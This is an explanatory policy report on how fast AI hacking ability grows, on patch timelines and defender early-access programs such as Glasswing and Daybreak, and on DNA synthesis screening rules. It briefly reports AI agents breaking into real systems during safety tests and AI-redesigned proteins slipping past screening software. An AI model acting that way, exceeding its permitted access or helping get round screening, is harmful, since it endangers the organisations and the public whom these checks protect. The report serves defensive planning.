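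The patch rows end when the fix comes out, but the lead time that matters runs until users have installed it, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

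The Covid-19 vaccine took eleven months, which was exceptionally fast. The previous record was probably about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. In 2020, scientists already had years of research on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, and governments paid for production before the trials had finished. Eleven months is therefore an optimistic estimate for a new virus, especially if scientists haven't studied similar ones.

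The American rule on DNA orders took so long mainly because the government missed its own deadline. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the May 2025 order allowed about three months to write the policy. The White House took 15 months longer, then left another 11 months before the policy takes full force. If it had met the deadline and kept the same phase-in, the lead time would have been 14 months instead of 29. By the calculation above, a safeguard that takes 14 months would be in time even at the faster rate. Planners who want to shorten a lead time should look for delays of this kind first, because removing them may be easier than speeding up the technical work.

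The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a safeguard that takes effect slowly by design, to give companies time to prepare. It requires manufacturers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU to design products securely, deal with flaws throughout a support period and provide security updates, normally free of charge. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of the remaining duties begin in December 2027. Products already on the market by then are generally exempt from those later duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, so insecure old devices could stay in use for years.

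The Act takes more than five years, counted from the European Commission's proposal in September 2022. Even the 36 months from entry into force would be too long in the example, where the slower growth rate leaves at most 31 months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and a buffer of 5.5 months, lawmakers would have to start such an Act when hacking ability was about one-ninetieth of the dangerous level and few people would be worried about it.

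### Why the hacking rate doesn't apply to biology

It would be a mistake to apply the doubling time for hacking to the DNA rule. Over the rule's 29 months, ability would double about six times, reaching 72 times its present level, and it's not clear what that number would mean. In the laboratory trial of novices, 5.2% of those with AI completed all three core tasks, and a 72-fold increase would put that rate above 100%. The trial also found no clear benefit from AI, so there is no established gain to double.

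Planners who borrowed the 4.7-month figure could err in either direction. They might dismiss a two-year rule as too slow, when practical laboratory ability may be growing much more slowly than that figure implies. Or they might assume smooth growth and miss a sudden change, for example if a new model corrected the one piece of bad advice that had been stopping most novices.

The buffer doesn't carry over to biology either, and AISI says its test supports no conclusions beyond hacking. Many specialized biology models, such as tools for designing proteins, have no buffer because researchers let anyone download them from the start. But someone who downloads a dangerous general model still needs a laboratory, materials and practice to cause biological harm, which gives defenders time they wouldn't have against a hacker.

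Even without a growth rate for biology, planners can tell that if a safeguard takes longer than the buffer, work on it has to begin before the leading models have the dangerous ability. The general lag of about four months is a crude proxy for the buffer in biology, but the precise number hardly matters, because even the fastest vaccine took 11 months. This reasoning does not determine what level of ability should start the work.

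### Keep dangerous models from spreading, or adapt?

Many safeguards take longer than the buffer, so one response is to try to make the buffer last indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes something close to this. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other malicious groups. As Toner describes the plan, governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard dangerous models against theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The argument for it is that enough people would attempt a catastrophic attack, society can't reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.

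Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with nearly all of those premises but rejects the conclusion. She argues that misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack the power grid, rather than on having the best model in the world. A government can watch the few companies that can afford to train the best model, but the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She compares this to a nuclear weapon that needs less uranium each year, until the government has to scrutinize anyone whose plot of land is large enough to supply it from traces in the soil. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive, and also less effective. She would rather use the buffer to train operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools, screen DNA orders, and prepare vaccines and protective equipment.

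Restricting access has had mixed results so far. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but an open-weight model with similar abilities arrived within about five months. Even before then, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking ability to well-meaning users. He took this to also be the view of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

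But one company holding back its own model is a weak test of the proposal, since its competitors could still train and publish theirs. Chip controls are a better test. According to Tom's Hardware, reduced access to advanced chips has allegedly made Zhipu delay its releases. If this and the measures against distillation did lengthen the buffer to nine months, the 24-month safeguard in the example would arrive about one month late instead of three to six, or two months early with Lyptus's growth rate. That would help, but the DNA rule would need a 29-month buffer if leading models already had the dangerous ability.

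Long lead times are a problem for adaptation too. Most of the measures Toner lists belong in the slow rows of the table, and a buffer of four to seven months leaves time for little more than patches and early access for defenders. She estimates that it often takes a couple of years before a capability runs on a good gaming chip, but criminals can rent a server instead of waiting. She concedes that the buffer could prove too short, or that operators of critical infrastructure could find it too hard to change their practices. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that open models also help with defense, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents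 broke in.

So Toner's approach depends heavily on starting early. She counts the buffer from when a clear forecast becomes possible. In biology, she thought that point had already come by the spring of 2025, when OpenAI had written that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. The DNA rule will take full effect about two and a half years after that. A rule that slow requires an early warning, and the laboratory trial suggests that this one did come early.

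In practice the two sides disagree less than the names of their positions suggest. Toner supports delaying the open release of new capabilities, and she has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. The table supports a temporary delay. A few extra months could be enough to finish a safeguard that would otherwise be slightly late, and would restrict freedom much less than permanent control of ordinary computers.

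The permanent version would also take time to put in place. Toner thinks the chip features it relies on still need a lot of technical work, and because several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, an American law wouldn't be enough. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN General Assembly called for such an agreement in December 1961, and the treaty took effect more than eight years later, in March 1970. Even at twice that speed, an agreement on AI would take longer than anything in the table.

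## What does fast growth in hacking ability ask of defenders?

Defenders mainly need to repair software faster once someone has found a flaw in it. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still check most of the flaws and approve and install the repairs, and those steps have sped up far less. Defenders also need to limit what an attacker can reach, because some old equipment will never get a repair and many attackers get in without using a software flaw.

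### From discovery to installation

A flaw goes through five steps before users are safe from it. Someone finds it. Someone then triages it by confirming that it is real and judging how serious it is. The finder reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs it.

AI has sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners found flaws more than ten times faster than before in the first month of the early-access program for Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. According to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), Mythos Preview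 also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its secure design.

Checking possible flaws is much slower than finding them. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and had 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were serious. The model's findings were mostly right, but its severity ratings were too high more than a third of the time, and people had to check each finding to learn which ratings were wrong.

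For the third step, the industry customarily keeps a flaw secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. This gives maintainers time to write the patch and users time to install it.

Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. That is probably too low, since the average can only include flaws that already had a patch, and most of those Anthropic had reported did not. Installing a patch then takes even longer. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median time to fix a flaw fully at 43 days, according to *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co.

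Attackers work much faster than that. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had shrunk to days, and it expected AI to shorten this further. A year later, the security researcher Himanshu Anand claimed that AI could turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026). That is one researcher's claim, but it fits the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3, in which public fixes led to working attacks for about $1,000 each.

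Defenders can gain the most time by installing patches faster. Suppose attackers need five days to build an attack from a patch and a company needs 43 days to install it, leaving the company exposed for 38 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 30 minutes, the exposure grows by only five days, to 43. Installing the patch within a week would limit the exposure to seven days, however fast the attackers are. Faster attackers also make more of the flaws in an unpatched system dangerous, because when an attack costs $1,000 instead of taking weeks of an expert's time, criminals can go after flaws that weren't worth the effort before.

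Anand draws a more radical conclusion, that the 90-day custom is dead. He cites ten unrelated researchers who found the same flaw in six weeks. If researchers can do that, so can criminals, and secrecy then mostly protects the criminals. Wiz and Calif separately discovered the PHP flaws, which supports his argument. But a shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. If they can't, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker who hadn't found it yet.

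### Early access for defenders

If criminals will soon have the same AI tools as defenders, developers can at least give defenders the tools first. Policy researchers call this strategy differential access and distinguish three levels. Developers promote low-risk tools as widely as possible. They manage access to riskier ones by checking identities, limiting what each customer can do and monitoring use. For the riskiest, they deny access by default and make exceptions for a few trusted defenders.

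The right level of access depends on the defender as well as the model. A good candidate for early access can keep a dangerous model secure and protects many other people, as the maker of an operating system does. By this standard, a small hospital with one overworked technician should not get the most capable models, although it may need help more than anyone. Developers can still help the hospital by giving access to the companies that make its software and security products.

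Project Glasswing began near the strictest level. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, it started with 12 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, then added about 40 operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for using the model. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reports that the program later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

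In August, Anthropic let many more business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but did not give them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it towards an attack. Customers therefore receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person has to approve each patch. Anthropic also vets security professionals who need more than this and relaxes the safeguards on its less capable models for them.

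OpenAI's program, Daybreak, started in May with more levels of access. It offered GPT-5.5 with the usual safeguards to everyone, a version with fewer restrictions to verified defenders working on systems they are authorized to protect, and a permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to specialists who test defenses by attacking them. In June, OpenAI let partner companies build the second version into their own security products, so customers benefit from the model but only the partners use it directly. In August, OpenAI added another specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is also for approved users only, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

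All of these arrangements depend on telling defenders from attackers. A stolen account or a dishonest employee could get past the checks. In November, the NCSC said that some attackers were buying access to AI models from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Delivering only patches and alerts is safer because someone who steals such an account gets a list of flaws in one company's code rather than a tool for attacking everyone.

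### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

Early access helps only if defenders fix what they find before attackers catch up. Companies that own their code have done this fairly well. Mozilla made 271 fixes, and the security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. But most of the flaws reported in open-source software had not yet been fixed.

The table follows open-source flaws of all severities through the chain. The May counts of reports and fixes come from the Cloud Security Alliance. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). For September and November, the number reported is the sum of fixed flaws and flaws still waiting for a fix.

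| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Fixed, as a share of those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is the fairer measure of Glasswing, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been tracking whether Glasswing lives up to its publicity. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the resulting rate of about 0.6% a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh because the findings include every crash or suspected flaw the model produced before any triage, according to the glossary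 to Anthropic's public record (2026).

This share is low partly because many reports are recent. More than half of those in the November row came after early September, so they were still within the 90 days. But the share is also low for the earliest reports. If all 217 fixes were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed about 14% of those flaws in more than five months. The true number of fixes is probably higher. Garrity found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's record, but even if maintainers had fixed all of them, the share would be only 28%.

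Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real, because Anthropic has marked about 1,650 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. The glossary explains part of this, since the rate deliberately counts duplicates as real. Garrity takes the duplicates as a sign that other people find flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but this argument is weakened by the glossary's definition, under which Anthropic uses the label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw.

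His other statistic is that attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws, as far as VulnCheck can tell. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the program.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for nearly everything. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the data fishy and the refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic now partly addresses his objection in its record by publishing a hash for each finding. A hash is a string of characters computed from the details, which outsiders can later use to check that Anthropic hasn't changed its description. But they still can't check whether the flaw is real until the details come out.

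The results for open-source software are poor by the standard of the adaptation buffer. Anthropic had recorded only about 200 open-source fixes by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

### Can AI write the patches too?

AI systems found and repaired software flaws without human help in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built the systems, which worked on widely used open-source software where the organizers had planted 70 flaws. According to DARPA's results, the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11.

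The contest was a favorable setting, because the organizers could check each patch automatically by rerunning the attack and then running the program's tests to see if anything had broken. A maintainer also has to consider, for example, whether the change fits the rest of the code and whether other software depended on the old behavior. Still, the models have improved a lot since 2025, and writing the patch is probably no longer the hardest part. Businesses used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this went faster than the open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

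Those volunteers have a growing backlog of reports. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting flaws, paused its program for internet software in March because maintainers couldn't keep up with AI-assisted discoveries. Many reports are also wrong. A language model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a maintainer has to study the code to check whether the flaw is real.

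Anthropic has the same shortage of reviewers, and its solution shifts some of the work to open-source maintainers. By October, it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It then launched a scanner that open-source projects can request, but their maintainers have to triage the results. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

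Daniel Stenberg, for example, maintains curl, a tool that much software uses to transfer data, and he received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were of low severity, and nine were still open. If each report took three hours, which is only a guess, he would have spent about 100 hours to find at most nine flaws that might matter. Anthropic's 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, so these results don't contradict it.

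AI companies are supporting defenders mostly with credits for their own models. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders generally. Credits can pay for automatic triage and better patches, but not for a volunteer's time. Anthropic has also donated $4 million directly to open-source security groups. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, run with the security company Trail of Bits, may be closer to what maintainers need because it helps projects turn reports into finished fixes. OpenAI said of Daybreak's expansion that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone", according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. More than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had joined Patch the Planet by June.

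### Installing patches on live systems

Installing patches is the riskiest step to automate. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes the reasons Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, gave in September. Attackers get a clear signal of success because an attack either works or fails, while defenders often have no such signal. Defenders also work on the systems they are trying to protect, so a patch that disables the company's remote access can do as much damage as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

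Wei's verifiability argument also applies to defense. A computer can check in seconds that a patch stops a particular attack, but it can't check as easily that payroll will still run afterward. The NCSC therefore suggests judging each automated action by its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can reverse it. By those criteria, updating the browsers on office laptops is a good candidate for automation, but updating a controller in a power station is not.

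Defenders can't patch some equipment because the manufacturer no longer supports it. In May, the NCSC told organizations to replace such equipment or bring it back under support, especially where it faces the internet, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. The problem is worst in industries such as energy, where machines last for decades and many were never meant to go online. Replacing them can take years, far longer than any plausible adaptation buffer. Disconnecting them or putting them behind a separate barrier is quicker, but has drawbacks if engineers have been running them remotely.

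### What governments advise

Official warnings became more urgent during 2026. In May, the NCSC told organizations to prepare for a wave of urgent updates, as The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The agency recommended automatic updates where possible, including "hot patching", which generally means installing a fix without restarting the system. In June, the Five Eyes alliance warned that leading AI models could transform cyber attack and defense within months rather than years.

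The strongest advice so far followed a new test by AISI. Its latest cyber range, called Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On December 1, Peter Haigh of the NCSC responded with the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, he advised organizations to:

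- identify and address flaws within hours, not days;
- cut off internet access for systems that don't need it;
- know which systems are connected and who is responsible for each;
- take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively;
- make sure they can isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services keep running.

Haigh cautioned that the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, and that the test doesn't show they could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

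The target of hours is far from current practice, since even a full day would be about 43 times faster than the median in Verizon's report. Few organizations could meet it for all their software, and trying to do so carelessly would cause the outages that Chismon worries about. The target makes more sense if "address" includes switching off a vulnerable service or blocking outside access until the patch has been tested. Planning for this means deciding which services can go down, who may switch them off and how customers will manage in the meantime.

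Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new. What AI's growth changes is how long organizations can get away with ignoring it.

### What attackers have done so far

The predicted surge in attacks was slow to appear. Martin reported on September 22 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's figures show no sign of a surge either. In the year to August 2026, 337 incidents needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives 429 and 204 for the year before. The NCSC may have changed how it counts, so the fall may not be real.

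The lack of a surge in attacks doesn't prove that the patches worked. Criminals may not have adopted the new tools yet, and spies try not to be noticed. A company can also take months to discover a break-in.

In late November, the NCSC reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes attackers using autonomous programs designed to help companies test their own defenses. The programs look for systems exposed to the internet and try simple ways in, such as weak passwords. Some victims had their systems broken into, and others temporarily lost services. The attackers ran the programs with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

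The size of the increase is unclear because the reports of the NCSC's warning mention several incidents but give no total. The cause is also uncertain. The increase began at about the time GLM-5.3 became available, but free versions of the attack programs also appeared in 2026, and the methods were simple enough that a weaker model might have carried them out.

More importantly, these attackers exploited bad passwords and carelessly exposed systems rather than new or unpatched flaws, so faster patching would not have stopped them. The NCSC blames these weaknesses on years of neglect, and AI made it easy to look for them across many systems at once. The AI models that broke into real systems during companies' own safety tests in the summer also used mostly basic methods, including reusing exposed passwords and keys.

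Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, warned in November of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The British government has committed £60 million to the first phase of a national system for automated defense and £70 million to a center that will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure. Those projects will take time, but most organizations can change default passwords and disconnect forgotten servers within days or weeks, and doing so would be worthwhile however fast or slowly hacking ability grows.

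## How does DNA synthesis screening work, and whom does it cover?

A company that makes DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the sequence is dangerous, and refuse the order if either check raises a concern. By October 2027, US policy will require these checks on purchases by federally funded life scientists. No federal rule covers private buyers, though many suppliers screen their orders voluntarily.

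### Why DNA is a chokepoint

Like the toxic molecules that the drug discovery program generated, a biological design does no harm until someone makes it in a laboratory. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The designs were only text until scientists made the DNA and tested it.

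Biology laboratories often order DNA online from specialist companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to act on it. Like other defenses outside the model, checking orders works regardless of which AI system helped with the design, or whether the buyer used AI at all.

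Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA companies, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organize the letter. DNA companies would bear most of the burden of screening, so their support is better evidence that it is practical than the AI executives' support.

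### What happens to an order

An order starts as a text file of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA or RNA. The supplier verifies the customer, usually by confirming the person's identity and connection to a real institution.

Then software checks the sequence, mostly by comparing it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 federal framework, the software looked for the known sequence most similar to every stretch of 200 nucleotides. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a stretch counted as a sequence of concern if this "best match" came from an organism or toxin on the government's control lists. The rule also covered the proteins that the DNA would encode, since different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

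An exception covered sequences identical to one in an unregulated organism. Dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so without the exception, screening would flag every order for one of those genes.

Software can't tell whether a customer wants a piece of a dangerous virus to make a vaccine or a weapon, so a person has to review the flagged orders. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. The supplier then makes the DNA, delays the order or refuses it, and may also report the order to the authorities. Suppliers often fill flagged orders, because many laboratories have good reasons to study dangerous organisms.

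Human review is the expensive part of screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the radio station KBIA that a near-match "sucks up the time and energy of a highly-paid employee". If a supplier receives 100,000 orders a month, the software flags 1% of them, and each flagged order takes half an hour to review, the supplier needs 500 hours of review a month, or about three full-time employees. If one order in a million is malicious and the software always catches it, reviewers will see about 10,000 flagged orders for each real threat.

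Screening also makes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. If it adds an average of $5 to an order, that is 1% of the price of a $500 gene but 10% of the price of a $50 gene. Suppliers who skip the checks save this money and deliver faster, so they may win business from careful competitors. Many suppliers follow a common procedure developed by an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but Gammack calls this largely an honor system and wants the government to enforce the procedure.

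### What the new American policy changes

NSTM-6, the White House policy of November 5, 2026, keeps the same basic steps but changes who checks that suppliers follow them. Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advised them to test their own screening from time to time. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the screening standards and test the "screeners" that check sequences. It will also run red-team tests, which imitate attackers to find weaknesses.

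To qualify under the policy, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

HHS and the Department of Agriculture will publish a list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Federally funded life scientists must then buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory), only from listed suppliers.

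Screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they can't resolve themselves. Central reporting lets investigators notice patterns that no single supplier could see. The eight years of records could also help them trace where material came from after an incident, but only if the supplier was covered.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain its money dishonestly. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

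Suppliers' main incentive is access to those customers. Gronvall had proposed something similar in her interview with KBIA, arguing that requiring federally funded scientists to use suppliers that screen would make screening a commercial advantage rather than a burden. The incentive should work well for companies that sell mostly to universities, but those that sell only to private customers have little to gain from qualifying.

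Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't qualify. The White House wrote that agencies should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI notes that there is no mechanism to enforce this. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. It is hard to predict how much of the private market the policy will cover, and a later president could change or withdraw it without congressional approval.

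### From resemblance to function

Comparing sequences with a list works only when a threat resembles something on the list. Proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job, and AI design tools now help biologists create such proteins deliberately. This is useful for developing medicines, but it makes this kind of screening less reliable. In October 2025, a paper in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests. Screening companies released fixes before the paper was published.

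The alternative is to check what a sequence would do. For example, software could look for genes known to help an organism cause disease, wherever they come from, or predict whether a new protein would act as a toxin. HHS (2023), in its guidance for suppliers, wanted screening to expand as knowledge and methods improved, to cover all sequences recognized as contributing to disease or toxicity.

The government did not prepare well for the change to checking by function, which suppliers were due to start on October 13, 2026, under the 2024 framework. Eleven days before the deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised guidance had not come out. How much the deadline still mattered was also unclear, because the president had ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework. ChinaTalk describes the framework as already scrapped,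 while Ram treats the deadline as real. NSTM-6 replaced the framework 23 days after the deadline and made NIST responsible for the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, so what checking by function means in practice now depends largely on NIST.

Checking by function is difficult because scientists don't know what many genes do, and a gene that helps make one organism dangerous may be harmless in another. A broader definition of danger is therefore likely to produce more false alarms. In the example above, raising the share of flagged orders from 1% to 2% would increase the number of reviewers needed from three to six.

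The predictions are also hard to check. A developer can check in seconds whether software recognizes a known toxin, but proving that a newly designed protein is toxic would mean making and testing it, which is slow and potentially dangerous. The *Science* paper did not show that its designs would be harmful. A screener could therefore score well on a standard test and still do badly on new designs.

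Good tests would still help find weak screeners. NIST has built a test dataset, and Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compares several tools on it. The *Hindustan Times* article argues that a screener's approval should not be permanent, because software that passes today may fail against methods developed next year, and somebody has to pay for the updates. NTI wants NIST to include AI-designed sequences in its tests. The fixes in 2025 suggest that developers can update the software fairly quickly once researchers report a problem, but this depends on friendly researchers finding it first.

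### What the critics say

Biosecurity experts generally welcomed NSTM-6 but found several gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting, includes the views of three of them.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he finds some key terms vague and has doubts about the minimum length of 50 nucleotides. He objects that the policy covers only federally funded researchers, and hopes it will push suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for skilled people acting alone to get dangerous material. He also expects a lot of extra work for biosafety staff at research institutions.

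Gronvall is more concerned about what screening can't cover. The policy applies only in the United States, and scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering a new sequence. These gaps weaken the case for calling DNA synthesis a chokepoint, because an attacker may be able to avoid it. She still considers screening necessary, but as one measure among many, and would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for pandemics. Those measures would also help against a natural pandemic, which screening can't prevent.

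Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary checks to verified ones real progress, but he worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

Endy's objection is the most urgent because the other steps depend on NIST's work. Suppliers can't send orders to a verified screener until NIST has verified one, and the government can't list qualified suppliers until those suppliers can send orders to one. The policy allows 340 days for all its phases, which is shorter than the White House's 15-month delay in writing it.

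A House bill, H.R. 3029, would authorize $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030 for NIST's work on screening, according to congress.wiki. The money would come out of funds authorized for NIST's other laboratory work, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

### What Congress could add

Addressing Esvelt's objection about private buyers would probably take a law. The broadest bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced in January 2026 with the support of Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, regardless of who funds those customers, and the Department of Commerce would write the rules. AEI reports that the bill would also set up audits and tests that imitate attacks. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security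 Framework*, it would create a place at NIST for testing new biosecurity tools and require a review of the gaps and overlaps in federal powers.

The main House bill is H.R. 10197. ChinaTalk describes a House bill by the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan, probably the same one, as narrower than the Senate's. NTI sees strengths in both numbered bills and wants Congress to combine them. In NTI's version, the rules would cover DNA suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and would apply to sales to both American and foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years.

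NTI wants Congress to pass the combined bill early in its next session, which begins in January 2027. The current bills lapse when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if a law passed in spring 2027, a one-year deadline would make the rules due in spring 2028, and suppliers would need more time to comply. Private buyers would therefore be covered at least several months after federally funded ones.

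California could act sooner through a state bill, AB 1864, that would set similar requirements. Gammack prefers a national law because suppliers would struggle with rules that differ by state. He has a stake in this, since his company would also find one set of rules easier to follow, but his argument seems right for a product shipped nationwide.

### Rules in other countries

The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory checks as part of a Biotech Act. EU laws often take more than a year to pass, and companies usually get additional time to comply.

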